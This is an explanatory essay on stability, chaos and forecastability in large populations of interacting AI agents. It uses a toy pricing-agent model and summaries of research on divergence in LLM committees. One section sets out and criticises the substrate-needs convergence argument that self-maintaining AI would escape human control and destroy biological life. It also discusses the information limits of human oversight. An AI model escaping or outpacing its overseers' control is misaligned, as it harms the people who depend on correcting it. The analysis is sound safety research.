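The pricing agents support Leveson's argument. Each has a failure rate of zero, so the expected number of failures is zero for any number of agents, yet 52 of them together are unstable. The calculations in the earlier sections would miss this danger if they counted only the failures of individual agents.

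Her approach has its own weakness, because a list of missing controls doesn't show how likely each one is to cause an accident. A company that has fifty such gaps and can afford to close five has to estimate those probabilities, at least roughly. So does a regulator deciding how many agents a company may run.

Probabilities can also cover instability if they are assigned to the right event. Suppose the shop normally runs 40 pricing agents but runs 101 on one day in fifty. On those days a shared error doubles every 42 minutes, so the chance of a runaway on any given day is about 2%, however reliable each agent is. Leveson's method is better for discovering that the number of agents and the strength of their influence matter, and the probabilistic method is then needed to estimate how often these exceed the limit.

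The cruise-control tests also suggest that requirements for single components can achieve more than her claim implies. If every car had to shrink the disturbances it receives, a line of any length would be string stable. Engineers had to study whole lines of cars to discover this requirement, but a manufacturer can test one car against it. A similar limit on how strongly each agent may react to others would be easier to enforce than a rule about how 30,000 agents behave together.

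### Damping, delay limits and halts

*Damping* makes each system return to rest faster. If the pricing agents corrected their own errors at rate 1.2 instead of 1, the loop gain of 52 agents would fall from 1.02 to 0.85, and the shop could run up to 60 agents. But each agent would respond less to a genuine change in the market. Weakening the influence between agents also lowers the loop gain. If each push fell from 0.02 to 0.01, up to 100 agents would be stable.

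Stability doesn't require changing every system. If two of the 52 agents ignored all the other prices, the remaining 50 would be stable. Gunter and colleagues cite a similar traffic experiment, in which a single automated car eliminated stop-and-go waves on a ring-shaped track.

Limits on delay help when a correction is meant to oppose an error, even though they don't reduce the size of the response. If the error swings up and down, a late correction can arrive after the error has changed direction and add to it. The loop is unstable if its gain is above 1 at the frequency where this happens. With a shorter delay, this happens only for faster swings, and most systems respond less to those. Shorter delays would not help the pricing agents, because their influence on each other adds to the error whenever it arrives.

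A halt temporarily reduces the loop gain to zero. If the shop stops its agents from seeing each other's prices for three hours, each one corrects its own error and only 5% of the error remains. When the halt ends, the old loop gain returns. With 52 agents, the error would take about six days to grow back, so halts would need to take up only about 2% of the time to keep it under control. With 101 agents, the error would grow back in three hours, so halts would need to take up half the time.

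## Why unstable trajectories are hard to predict

A halt works best before an error has grown large, so the shop needs to know how far ahead it can forecast its agents' prices. If errors grow exponentially, a forecast remains useful for a time

T = ln(tolerance / initial error) / λ

This time is the *forecast horizon*. The tolerance is the largest acceptable error, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every day, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69, per day. The table sets the tolerance at 1.

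| Initial error | Horizon if errors double every day | Horizon if they double every two days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 days | 6.6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 days | 20 days |
| 1 in a million | 20 days | 40 days |
| 1 in a billion | 30 days | 60 days |

If errors double daily, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only ten days to the period we can predict. Halving the growth rate of errors doubles that period, so slowing that growth is often more useful than measuring better.

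The growth rate usually varies along a trajectory, so the formula needs an average. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines this average, the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*, as

λ = (1/K) × ln(largest stretching over K steps)

If ten steps can stretch a tiny disturbance at most a thousandfold, its average exponential growth rate, λ, is 0.69 per step. A forecast that starts at an unusually sensitive moment will fail sooner than this average suggests.

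### Chaos, runaway growth and tipping

The formula applies only while the error is small. What happens afterwards depends on the kind of instability.

In *runaway growth*, the quantity itself keeps increasing. An error of 1p shared by the shop's 52 agents reaches £10 after about ten doublings, or two weeks. Someone who thought the error started at 2p would expect it to reach £10 only 35 hours earlier. The approximate date of serious trouble is therefore not hard to forecast, even though the price on a given day is.

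In *chaos*, nearby trajectories separate but stay within bounds. A simple example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. After nine steps, 0.100 becomes 0.200 and 0.101 becomes 0.712. The difference has grown from 0.001 to 0.512, but neither number can leave the range. For nearly every starting number, the results spread evenly over that range in the long run, so their average is predictable.

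*Tipping* is a choice between alternative outcomes. Suppose 100 agents each use one of two file formats and switch to whichever is more common. If the initial split is close to even, miscounting a few agents can reverse the forecast. Once nearly all use the same format, small disturbances die out and the outcome is easy to predict.

### Learning players that never settle

Systems that learn from each other can produce these kinds of behaviour even when their rules contain no randomness. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated two players who repeatedly play a game with 50 possible moves and randomly chosen payoffs. Each player scores every move by how well it would have done against the opponent's past play, and uses high-scoring moves more often. In some games the players settled on fixed strategies, and in others their strategies cycled or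 changed chaotically.

Play was usually stable when one player's gain was the other's loss and both soon forgot the past, and usually unstable when their payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with those in earlier experiments on people and suggested that real decisions may be near or inside the chaotic region. However, most of those experiments used much simpler games.

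Prediction becomes much harder as the number of dimensions in which the strategies vary increases. If they vary in only two, an observer can look for a similar moment in the past and see what came next. Dividing each dimension into ten parts gives 100 cases to record. With 20 dimensions there are 10^20 cases, and a similar moment may never have occurred. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that relies on past data, but they tested only one family of learning rules. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds chaos even with two players and two moves each, though prediction is easier in so few dimensions. It leaves open whether more sophisticated learners would behave in the same way.

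In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) calculated the conditions under which learning always leads to one resting point, and found that their range shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. Chaos becomes more common if the players' interests conflict, while if their interests align there are more often several resting points, as in tipping.

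This result comes mainly from mathematical analysis, because large games are very hard to simulate. A game with ten players and ten moves each has 100 billion payoffs. The games are also random, like May's ecosystems, whereas people can design real markets to be more stable. Sanders and colleagues also found that some games looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, which makes it harder to classify a system by watching it.

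In *Agentic Markets*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) survey research on markets in which learning agents set prices, make bids or order stock. They warn that the agents may not reach an equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing its strategy alone, even if one exists. But learning agents do converge in certain kinds of market. In a *potential game*, changes in each agent's payoff follow one function common to all of them, so an agent that changes its strategy to raise its own payoff also raises that function. Learning also converges under *strategic complements*, where an increase in one agent's action makes an increase more worthwhile for the others.

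A system can converge on a bad outcome. If the shop capped its agents' prices, for example, runaway prices would settle at the cap. That outcome would be stable and easy to predict, but customers would pay too much.

A *Lyapunov function* can prove that a system is stable without a forecast of its whole path. It is a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest, like the height of a ball rolling into a valley. Bichler and colleagues discuss how to use such functions for learning agents, including agents whose choices have fixed limits. Finding one for a given market is hard, and for a market of language-model agents it would first require a reliable mathematical description of the market.

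### How runs of language-model agents diverge

Language models calculate with continuous numbers but write in separate tokens, so a tiny disturbance inside the model usually leaves the next token unchanged. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compares pairs of runs in which a model reasons step by step. At first both runs contain the same tokens, and the difference between their internal states may shrink. Once one token differs, the runs diverge quickly. A test that ended before this point would make the model look stable when it is not.

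In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) disturbed a model's internal state to find when its output was most sensitive. The model was writing messages for a committee of five agents discussing health policy. The disturbance changed the text within the next ten tokens in 11.8% of trials when the two leading candidates for the next token were close, and in none of 2,560 trials when one candidate was well ahead. The researchers followed 15 changes to the end of the discussion. All of them left lasting differences in wording, but only three changed the committee's final decision. Because the researchers had selected these 15 cases, the result does not estimate how often a changed token alters a decision.

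An earlier experiment separated sensitivity to small changes from ordinary randomness. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) controlled the computing conditions so closely that repeating a run exactly gave an identical discussion. They then reworded or reformatted the scenario without changing its meaning. The committees' preferences still drifted apart over 20 rounds, often far enough to change the recommendation. Agents that judged the case without discussion were often less sensitive to the wording.

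The researchers also ran committees on commercial models at *temperature 0*, a setting meant to make a model always choose the most likely next token. They repeated one health scenario about 20 times for each arrangement and measured how fast the committees' preferences separated.

| Committee | λ per round | Rounds for the difference to double |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 0.022 | 31 |
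| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 13 |
| Several models, no assigned roles | 0.095 | 7 |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 13 |

For the least stable committee, a tenfold increase in the difference would take about 24 rounds, longer than the discussion lasted. Part of this growth may come from new noise that the companies' servers add in every round. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim call λ a practical index of instability and do not claim to have proved chaos. Mixing different models protects against shared mistakes, but without assigned roles it also made this committee's conclusions harder to predict.

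Shortening the agents' memory from the last 15 arguments to the last three also lowered the growth rate, λ, in all four scenarios tested. Galla and Farmer's players were likewise less stable with long memory, although they remembered payoffs rather than arguments.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found more direct evidence of chaos in models that were fed a weighted average of all possible next tokens, rather than the usual single chosen token. In the smallest model, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, compared with 7 of 192 repeating ones. This shows that a trained language model can be part of a chaotic system. It is only weak evidence of how often ordinary agents are chaotic, because they write one token at a time and their context keeps growing.

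Interaction can widen a difference, but it can also narrow one. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same strategic personality in different formats. The agents then played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 98% of the time with a plain description and 23% with a more descriptive one. This 75-percentage-point gap was almost three times the average gap against opponents with fixed rules. Interaction also widened the gap for a Claude model and a Gemini model, but slightly narrowed it for a DeepSeek model.

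Tests of single agents can help predict which disturbances will last. *ValueFlow* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the values expressed by one layer of agents and followed the effect through later layers. Disturbances persisted when single agents were easily influenced on the altered value, and otherwise died out quickly.

### What remains predictable

Averages can be steady even when single results vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of software agents on a standard set of 500 programming tasks. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one agent wrote that it would search for a piece of code, while the other wrote that it would check the source code. The first agent failed and the second succeeded.

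One model in the study solved 34.4% of tasks on average, and this figure typically varied by only about 1.5 percentage points between repetitions of the whole set. But in five attempts at each task, the model would be expected to solve 15.5% of tasks every time and 52.9% at least once, so success on more than a third of the tasks depended on the run. It is therefore much easier to forecast how many tasks the model will complete than whether it will complete a particular one.

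Making the runs more repeatable did not remove this variation. For the same model in a simpler agent system, setting the temperature to 0 delayed the typical first difference between runs from token 5 to token 56 and lowered the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

These averages were steady because the runs were separate. If 30,000 agents act on each other's work, they may all follow whichever path the first few happen to take. An average can also be misleading after tipping. If all the agents end up using one of two file formats, an average forecast that half will use each describes an outcome that never happens.

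In markets, agents' average behaviour can be predictable even if their choices never settle. Bichler and colleagues describe *no-regret* learners, which in the long run do at least as well on average as they would have with the best single fixed action. The combined record of their choices approaches a known set of patterns. But that set may be large and may include actions that are plainly worse than an available alternative.

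Slower recovery from shocks is sometimes a sign that a system is approaching instability, and it would be one if the shop kept adding pricing agents. Under steady random shocks, the average price would also wander about five times as far with 50 agents as with 26. The shop can observe both changes without knowing the underlying formula.

However, recovery can also slow down for reasons other than an approaching instability, such as a staff shortage. Suppose slower recovery comes before 90% of instabilities but also occurs in 5% of ordinary weeks, and that one week in 500 comes before an instability. Then only about one slowdown in 29 would come before an instability. Such a warning could still justify a minor response, such as adding no new agents for a week, but hardly a complete shutdown.

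Some instabilities give no such warning. If the shop goes from 40 agents to 101 overnight, nobody can observe a gradual approach to instability. A large shock can also destabilise a system that recovers quickly from small ones.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Optimising systems may react to a forecast, which can make it wrong. Suppose 100 agents can use either of two servers and want the less busy one. If a forecast says fewer than 50 will use server A, they all choose A. If it says 50 or more will, they all choose B. Any forecast the agents see will therefore be wrong, even though they follow a simple rule. The company running the agents could avoid the problem by assigning them to servers or telling each one to choose at random.

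In other cases a forecast brings about what it predicts. Agents that expect prices to fall may sell at once and cause the fall. Forecasters can allow for this if they know how strongly the agents will react, but agents that learn may change their reaction after each forecast.

Learning and updates can also change λ. In the committee experiments, λ depended on how many past arguments the agents could read, a setting that a company can change in a minute. A forecast horizon calculated before such a change may no longer apply, even if the model's weights haven't changed. The company can keep estimating λ from recent runs, but a learning system may change faster than the estimates improve.

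### Whether control can keep up

Some people draw a much stronger conclusion from unpredictability. They argue that AI able to maintain and reproduce its own machinery would eventually destroy all biological life, whatever goals its designers gave it. Their theory is called *substrate-needs convergence*, after the hardware, or substrate, that such AI depends on. The argument has four steps:

1. The AI's actions have more effects on the world than any controller can model, including effects on the AI itself.
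2. Some of these effects help parts of the machinery to survive and spread, so those parts become more common, much as in biological evolution.
3. The conditions that suit machinery differ from those that people need.
4. No controller can detect and correct all the resulting changes, so over time the needs of the machinery prevail.

*Designing for perpetual control* compares lasting control of a continually learning machine to perpetual motion. It asks whether such a machine, given enough time, must take one of the many paths that end in disaster.

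The comparison with a perpetual motion machine is weak because such a machine has to run without outside energy, whereas a controller can keep using energy and new measurements. The phrase "given enough time" also doesn't establish that disaster is certain, because the total risk from any hazard can stay below certainty if the yearly risk falls fast enough.

The main reply to the fourth step is that feedback corrects errors without predicting them. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast, because it only needs to measure the temperature and control a powerful enough heater.

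Error correction in computers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a system keeps three copies of its goals, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted each day. If the system compares the copies daily and repairs any that differs from the other two, at least two will be corrupted on the same day about once in 900 million years. Without repairs, at least two would be corrupted within 3,000 years.

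Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that future AI institutions could use such methods to pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. It recognises that learning may change a system's behaviour so that it stops following a written goal, even if the goal itself is preserved. It therefore suggests restoring systems to a tested state, having other AI systems retest them, and letting many systems with slightly different experience vote on decisions. Voting removes drift only if the drift is effectively random, and present-day models often make the same mistakes. The argument also depends on people first learning how to give AI the intended goals, which the paper acknowledges they cannot yet do.

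One objection to substrate-needs convergence is that the same reasoning would apply to humanity, which also keeps learning and changing its surroundings. Supporters answer that people depend on the living world and so have a constant reason to preserve it, while self-sustaining machines would not. This difference is relevant, but it does not show that the machines cannot be controlled.

The theory is most convincing about effects that nobody measures. A thermostat does not respond to carbon monoxide, and a controller that only checks whether AI factories meet their production targets will not detect that they are slowly poisoning the soil. This is a reason to monitor what people need to live, but it does not prove that no set of measurements could be enough. To establish the fourth step, supporters would have to compare the control required with the control available, and they have not measured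 either.

### What feedback costs

Control theory can measure how much control a simple unstable system needs. The *data-rate theorem*, developed around 2000, gives the minimum rate at which information must reach the controller. Suppose a controller knows that an error lies within a range of width 1, and errors double every hour. After an hour the range has width 2. With one bit of information, the controller can learn which half contains the error, which brings the width back to 1, and it then pushes the system towards zero. One bit an hour only keeps the uncertainty constant, so the controller needs more than one bit an hour to reduce it.

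If 30,000 separate systems each have an error that doubles every hour, their controllers together need more than 30,000 bits of information an hour. That is about eight bits a second, which is negligible for a computer network but far more than human reviewers can supply. About 50 transcripts a week reach a person at Anthropic, and a yes-or-no verdict on each supplies at most 50 bits, while the 30,000 systems would need over five million bits a week. People could still set the rules for automatic controllers and check how well they work.

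The rate at which a controller needs information depends on the number of errors that grow independently, which may be much smaller than the number of agents. With 101 pricing agents, the differences between their prices shrink and only the shared error grows. A controller that measures the average price therefore needs only about 1.5 bits an hour, however many prices there are.

Delay is often a more serious problem than the amount of data. If errors double every hour and a correction arrives ten hours late, the error has grown a thousandfold and the controller may lack the power to reverse it. The theorem in this form assumes a linear system with known rules, so it cannot show that any particular population of learning agents is controllable. But it does show that unpredictability alone does not rule out control, since feedback can stabilise a system whose path nobody could forecast for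 more than a few hours.

### Deciding without probabilities

Beyond the forecast horizon, people may still have to decide whether to connect thousands of agents. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a single probability can hide how little anyone knows. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The brief separates three questions:

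- How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? One side in six certainly has a star, so the *belief* is 1/6.
- How far could a star still be possible? Only two sides are certainly blank, so the *plausibility* is 4/6.
- How probable is a star? Judging from the three visible sides, a reasonable estimate is 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance, and the probability depends on how we fill that gap. Someone who gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star would put the probability at 5/12 instead of 1/3.

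Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Two experts could both give a 25% probability of catastrophe based on very different amounts of evidence. One might have 25% of the evidence pointing towards catastrophe, 75% against it and no ignorance. The other might have 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. More research could change the second expert's view much more than the first's.

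These answers can guide a decision but not settle it. Suppose a company is considering whether 30,000 agents will become unstable if they share one database. It assigns 5% to evidence for instability, 55% to evidence against it and 40% to ignorance. Instability would cost £10 million, and dividing the agents into separate groups would prevent it for £1 million. Lohn's formula divides the evidence for instability by the total evidence for and against it, giving a probability of 8.3% and an expected loss of £830,000. On that figure alone, the company would leave the agents connected. But the belief of 5% and the plausibility of 45% imply an expected loss between £500,000 and £4.5 million.

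Separation would be worthwhile across the whole range if it cost £300,000, and nowhere in it at £5 million. At £1 million, the decision depends on how the company treats ignorance, and a cheap trial to reduce that ignorance could be the best choice. If the harm were irreversible, the case for acting on its plausibility would be stronger.

The method has serious limits. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on probability, particularly when experts conflict. Different rules for combining experts' answers can also give very different results. In one of the brief's examples, one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, the combined belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. Either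 way, the experts' answers are guesses, and experts have had less practice judging the strength of evidence than giving probabilities.

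## How stability should be defined for many optimising systems

A company that is deciding whether to connect thousands of agents also has to say what it wants to avoid. The everyday sense of stability explains why 52 pricing agents run away together when 50 do not, but a rule for a real population needs a definition that meets five demands:

1. It covers a changing number of systems, because companies start and stop agents all the time.
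2. It covers random shocks that keep arriving.
3. It covers large shocks as well as small ones.
4. It covers systems that learn, and so change how they react.
5. It separates states that people accept from states that they reject.

Mathematicians and engineers have defined stability in many ways, mostly for problems that involved only some of these demands. We can test these definitions on the shop with one pricing agent per product. Each agent corrects the error in its own price at a rate of £1 an hour for each £1 of error, and each £1 of error in one price pushes every other price up by 2p an hour.

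### Small disturbances and steady ones

Let x be the list of all the price errors and |x| the largest of them. The correct prices are *stable in Lyapunov's sense*, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, if for every ε above 0 there is a δ above 0 such that

if |x(0)| < δ, then |x(t)| < ε at all later times

The prices are *Lyapunov stable* if we can keep errors as small as we like by starting them small enough. The prices are *asymptotically stable* if small errors also shrink towards zero. With 50 agents the prices meet both definitions, and with 52 they meet neither. With 51, an error that all the agents share neither grows nor shrinks, so the prices are Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable.

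Both definitions describe one small disturbance after which nothing else happens. *Input-to-state stability* allows for disturbances that continue. If u is the outside push on the prices, it requires that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |u|)

Here β fades to zero with time, and γ is zero without a push and grows with the size of the push. The starting errors therefore stop mattering, and a limited push can cause only a limited error. Suppose rising costs push every price up by 10p an hour. The shared error then levels off at 45p with 40 agents and at £5 with 50. Both shops are input-to-state stable, although few shopkeepers would be happy with a £5 error.

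This definition works for random shocks only if their size has an upper limit. Many models allow shocks of any size, with larger ones being rarer, so γ gives no limit on the error.

### When the agents' reactions or links change

*Structural stability* is about changes to the rules instead of the prices. The rules dx/dt = f(x) are structurally stable if there is an η above 0 such that any rules differing from f by less than η, in both their values and their slopes, produce the same pattern of trajectories. Two patterns are the same if a continuous, reversible relabelling of the states turns one set of trajectories into the other.

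The shop with 40 agents is structurally stable, since it still recovers if each push rises from 2p to 2.1p. The shop with 51 is not, because the slightest change in the pushes can make shared errors grow or shrink. The shop with 52 is also structurally stable, because it is just as prone to runaway prices after a 1% change in the pushes. The term therefore describes how firmly a system keeps its behaviour, good or bad. It partly covers systems that learn, but only if learning changes them slightly, and a new model may react to other prices quite differently from the old one.

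Links between agents can also appear and disappear. In *Large-Scale Systems*, Siljak multiplies the influence of each part j on each part i by a factor e_ij(t), which can vary between 0 (disconnected) and 1 (full strength). A state is *connectively stable* if it is stable for every possible pattern of these factors over time. Siljak proves that it is enough to check the single case in which every link is at full strength and every influence is at its greatest size. For the pricing agents, that check again gives the limit of 50.

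The check uses only the size of each influence, so it holds even if we don't know whether agents push each other up or down. This makes it cautious. If the directions were random, it would still limit the system to 50 agents, while May's formula would allow far more.

Engineers still use the idea. *A Connectively Stable and Robust DAPI Control Scheme for Islanded Networks* (2025) applies it to microgrids, small local electricity networks that disconnect from each other and reconnect. An agent that leaves the shop is like a microgrid that disconnects. An agent that joins is covered only if the calculation already included a place for it, so the designer has to know the maximum number of agents in advance.

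### When agents join and leave

If new agents keep arriving with wrong prices, the errors in the shop never settle at zero, however well the agents correct themselves, so the shop cannot be asymptotically stable. *Modeling and stability analysis of live systems with time-varying dimension* (Mironchenko, 2025) therefore treats each arrival as an outside disturbance and applies input-to-state stability. Under this kind of stability, if the newcomers' errors shrink towards zero over time, the errors of the whole system do too.

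Franceschelli and Frasca (2019), in *Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus*, calculate how far such a system can stray. They compare it at each step to the state where it would settle if nobody else joined or left. Under their conditions, a system that starts close enough to this moving target stays within about

R = (B + H) / (1 − c/b)

of it. B limits how far the target moves in one step, H limits the errors that newcomers bring, and c is the largest fraction of an error that can remain after one step. The number of agents can't fall below b² times its previous value in a single step. The result requires b to be larger than c.

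Suppose B and H are both 1p and c is 0.8. If agents never leave, b is 1 and R is 10p. If up to 19% can leave in one step, b is 0.9 and R rises to 18p. If 36% can leave in one step, b equals c and there is no guarantee. Departures matter because R measures a kind of average error, and the average rises when accurate agents leave.

An average can also hide one very bad agent. In this measure, 9,999 correct prices and one that is £100 too high count as an error of £1. *Scalable input-to-state stability*, which *Scalability in nonlinear network systems affected by delays and disturbances* (2020) defines, limits the worst agent instead:

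largest error at time t ≤ β(largest starting error, t) + γ(largest push on any agent), for every N

The functions β and γ must be the same for every number of agents, N. The shop fails this test because the effect of a push grows without limit as N approaches 51. It would pass if each agent divided a total influence of 0.5 among all the others. Any outside push could then cause an eventual error of at most twice its hourly size, whether the shop had ten agents or ten million.

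*Sufficient Conditions for String Stability* (2025) likewise requires string stability, which the cruise-control systems lacked, to hold for chains of every length. *Network Systems and String Stability* (2017) compares several definitions that are not equivalent, so anyone who claims string stability has to say which one they mean. A designer who does not know how large a network will become can analyse an infinite one instead. *A relaxed small-gain theorem for infinite networks* (2020) gives conditions under which bounds for the infinite network also hold for finite parts of it, whatever their size.

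A limit that holds for every fixed number of agents may still fail while the number is changing, just as switching between two stable strategies can cause instability. *Stability of Multi-Dimensional Switched Systems with an Application to Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets conditions on how long a system must spend, on average, in each arrangement, where some arrangements may be unstable. In the shop, a shared error grows at 2% an hour with 52 agents and shrinks at 22% an hour with 40. If newcomers copy the current error, one hour with 40 agents offsets 11 hours with 52.

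### Large shocks

So far the shop has had only one resting state. Suppose instead that its agents recover from any average error below £2, but above £2 they keep raising prices in response to each other until they reach a cap at £10. The shop now has two resting states, one at the correct prices and one at the cap.

*Basin stability* is the chance of returning to a chosen resting state after a random shock of any size. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, define it as

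S = Vol(B ∩ Q) / Vol(Q)

where Q is the set of states that a shock might produce, B is the basin of attraction, and Vol is volume. If a shock is equally likely to leave the average error anywhere between zero and £10, the basin stability of the correct prices is 20%. If an update lowers the threshold from £2 to £1, it falls to 10%, even though the agents still correct an error of 1p as fast as before.

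Menck and colleagues describe the same effect in a simple model of the Amazon rainforest. Trees bring rain, so forest survives only while it covers more than a critical share of the land. As the climate dries, this share rises and the basin of the forest state shrinks. The forest still recovers from small losses at the same rate, so monitoring only for slower recovery would give no warning.

A design that scores better on small-shock stability can score worse on large-shock stability. In networks of 100 linked oscillators, randomly rewiring the links improved a standard measure of resistance to small disturbances but lowered basin stability, the large-shock measure. Menck and colleagues think that real power grids and brains, whose wiring lies between regular and random, may be a compromise between the two kinds of stability.

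Basin stability is easy to estimate, even for large systems. Researchers simulate the system from random starting points and count how often it returns to the stable state. With 500 runs, the standard error is at most about 2.3 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 20% from 10%. But even if the system returned in all 500 runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

Basin stability also does not account for how likely each shock is. If 99% of real shocks leave the average error below £2, the shop returns to the correct prices at least 99% of the time, not 20%. Menck and colleagues point out this limitation and suggest weighting each shock by how often it happens.

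### Staying within a safe set

A set of states S is *invariant* if a trajectory that starts in it never leaves:

if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S at all later times

Suppose people accept any prices within £2 of the correct ones, each agent divides an influence of 0.5 among the others, and outside events push a price by at most £1 an hour. When a price is £2 too high, its agent pulls it down at £2 an hour, while the other agents push it up by at most £1 an hour and outside events by at most another £1. So the price can never be more than £2 too high and, by the same argument, never more than £2 too low. These limits hold for any number of agents.

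Defining stability as invariance lets people choose which states count as safe. The system does not have to come to rest, so prices may wander chaotically as long as they stay within £2. However, invariance can be very hard to prove for complicated systems. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) notes that direct methods of finding basins of attraction become inefficient in many dimensions and tend to underestimate the basins. A search for a safe invariant set is likely to have the same problems.

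When a proof is out of reach, simulation can estimate *survivability*. Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, define it as the share of states in a desirable region from which the system stays in that region until time t:

S(t) = Vol(starting states that stay in the region until t) / Vol(region)

In one model of the carbon in the air, sea and land, some starting points lead the land to turn to desert and later recover. This counts as a success under basin stability because the system returns to its resting state, but civilisation would have collapsed in the meantime. As people took more carbon from the land, survivability fell while basin stability stayed at its maximum for a long time, because the model still had only one resting state.

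No definition in the table below meets all five demands.

| Definition | Changing number | Random shocks | Large shocks | Learning | Acceptable state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov and asymptotic | No | No | No | No | No |
| Input-to-state | If arrivals count as pushes | Only with an upper limit | If it holds from every starting state | No | No |
| Structural | No | No | No | Small changes only | No |
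| Connective | Up to a known maximum | No | In Siljak's main version | Limited changes in links | No |
| Size-independent | Any fixed number | Only with an upper limit | If it holds from every starting state | No | No |
| Basin | No | One shock at the start | Yes | No | No |
| Survivability | No | One shock at the start | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invariance of a safe set | If proved for every number | Only with an upper limit | Up to the stated limit | If proved for every change | Yes |

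### Stability as time to escape

If shocks have no upper limit, a system that people try to hold in a safe set usually leaves it in the end. We can then ask how long that takes. Picture the state as a ball in a valley that random shocks keep shaking. To escape, the ball has to cross a barrier of height h. If the shocks are weak and frequent, and D measures their strength, the mean time to escape is roughly

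mean time ≈ C × e^(h/D)

where C is a time typical of the system's own motion. The physicist Hendrik Kramers derived a result of this form in 1940. The table sets C at one hour and assumes that escapes are independent and equally likely at any time.

| Barrier relative to noise (h/D) | Mean time to escape, one system | Mean time to the first escape among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 years | 2 hours |
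| 15 | 370 years | 2 weeks |
| 20 | 55,000 years | 5.5 years |
| 25 | 8 million years | 820 years |

Defining stability by the mean time to escape from the safe set links it to failure probability, because a mean of T years amounts to a constant hazard of 1/T a year. A system with a mean of 1,000 years has a 0.1% chance of escaping in any one year, and most people would call it stable. Among 10,000 such systems, the first escape comes after about five weeks on average, and the chance of at least one in a year is over 99.99%.

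To bring that chance down to 1% a year, each system would need a mean time of about a million years, which in the formula means raising h/D from about 16 to 23. A moderate improvement or decline in design can therefore greatly lengthen or shorten the mean time. If an update lowers the barrier by 30%, a system's mean time drops from a million years to about 1,000, with hardly any visible change in its daily behaviour.

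If the same shocks affect all 10,000 systems in the same way, the systems escape together, after an average of 1,000 years instead of five weeks.

Within one group, adding agents can raise or lower the barrier relative to the noise. The next table shows how hard it is for the *average* price in the shop without a cap to drift £2 from its correct level, measured by h/D relative to that of a lone agent.

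| Agents | Each agent gets its own shocks | All agents get the same shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 13 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 8.8 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 |

Separate shocks partly cancel out in the average, so the group becomes steadier as it grows to about 25 agents. Beyond that, the agents' influence on each other outweighs this benefit, and at 50 agents the average is no steadier than a single price. If the same news reaches every agent, the shocks don't cancel out, and each new agent makes the group less stable. Whether more agents are safer therefore depends on whether the shocks are separate or shared, a distinction missing from all the classical definitions.

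The exponential formula also underestimates the risk of escape when large shocks are fairly common. Suppose shocks twice as large are only four times as rare. Escapes then come mostly from single large jumps, and doubling the distance to the edge of the safe set makes escapes about four times as rare, instead of many thousands of times as rare. Market crashes and cyberattacks may be closer to this pattern than to the steady shaking of a ball.

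### Stable in a state that people reject

An optimising system, in Flint's sense, returns to its target after a disturbance, so it is stable towards that target by definition. A whole population can be just as stable in a state that nobody chose. In one of Hellmann and colleagues' examples, a network of 16 model neurons always ends up firing in unison, which represents an epileptic seizure. Under most of the definitions above, the seizure is the stable state and the healthy, irregular firing is a temporary disturbance.

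The shop can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose it runs 52 agents under the original rules, with a cap, and every price has reached the cap, £10 above its correct level. If the manager resets one price to its correct level, the other 51 agents push it back to the cap in about four hours. Removing one agent leaves the other prices at the cap, but removing two brings the loop gain below 1, and all the remaining prices start to fall.

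Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, studies this kind of persistence in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends to reach the same outcome regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and who leads matters little. It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by changing that person's.

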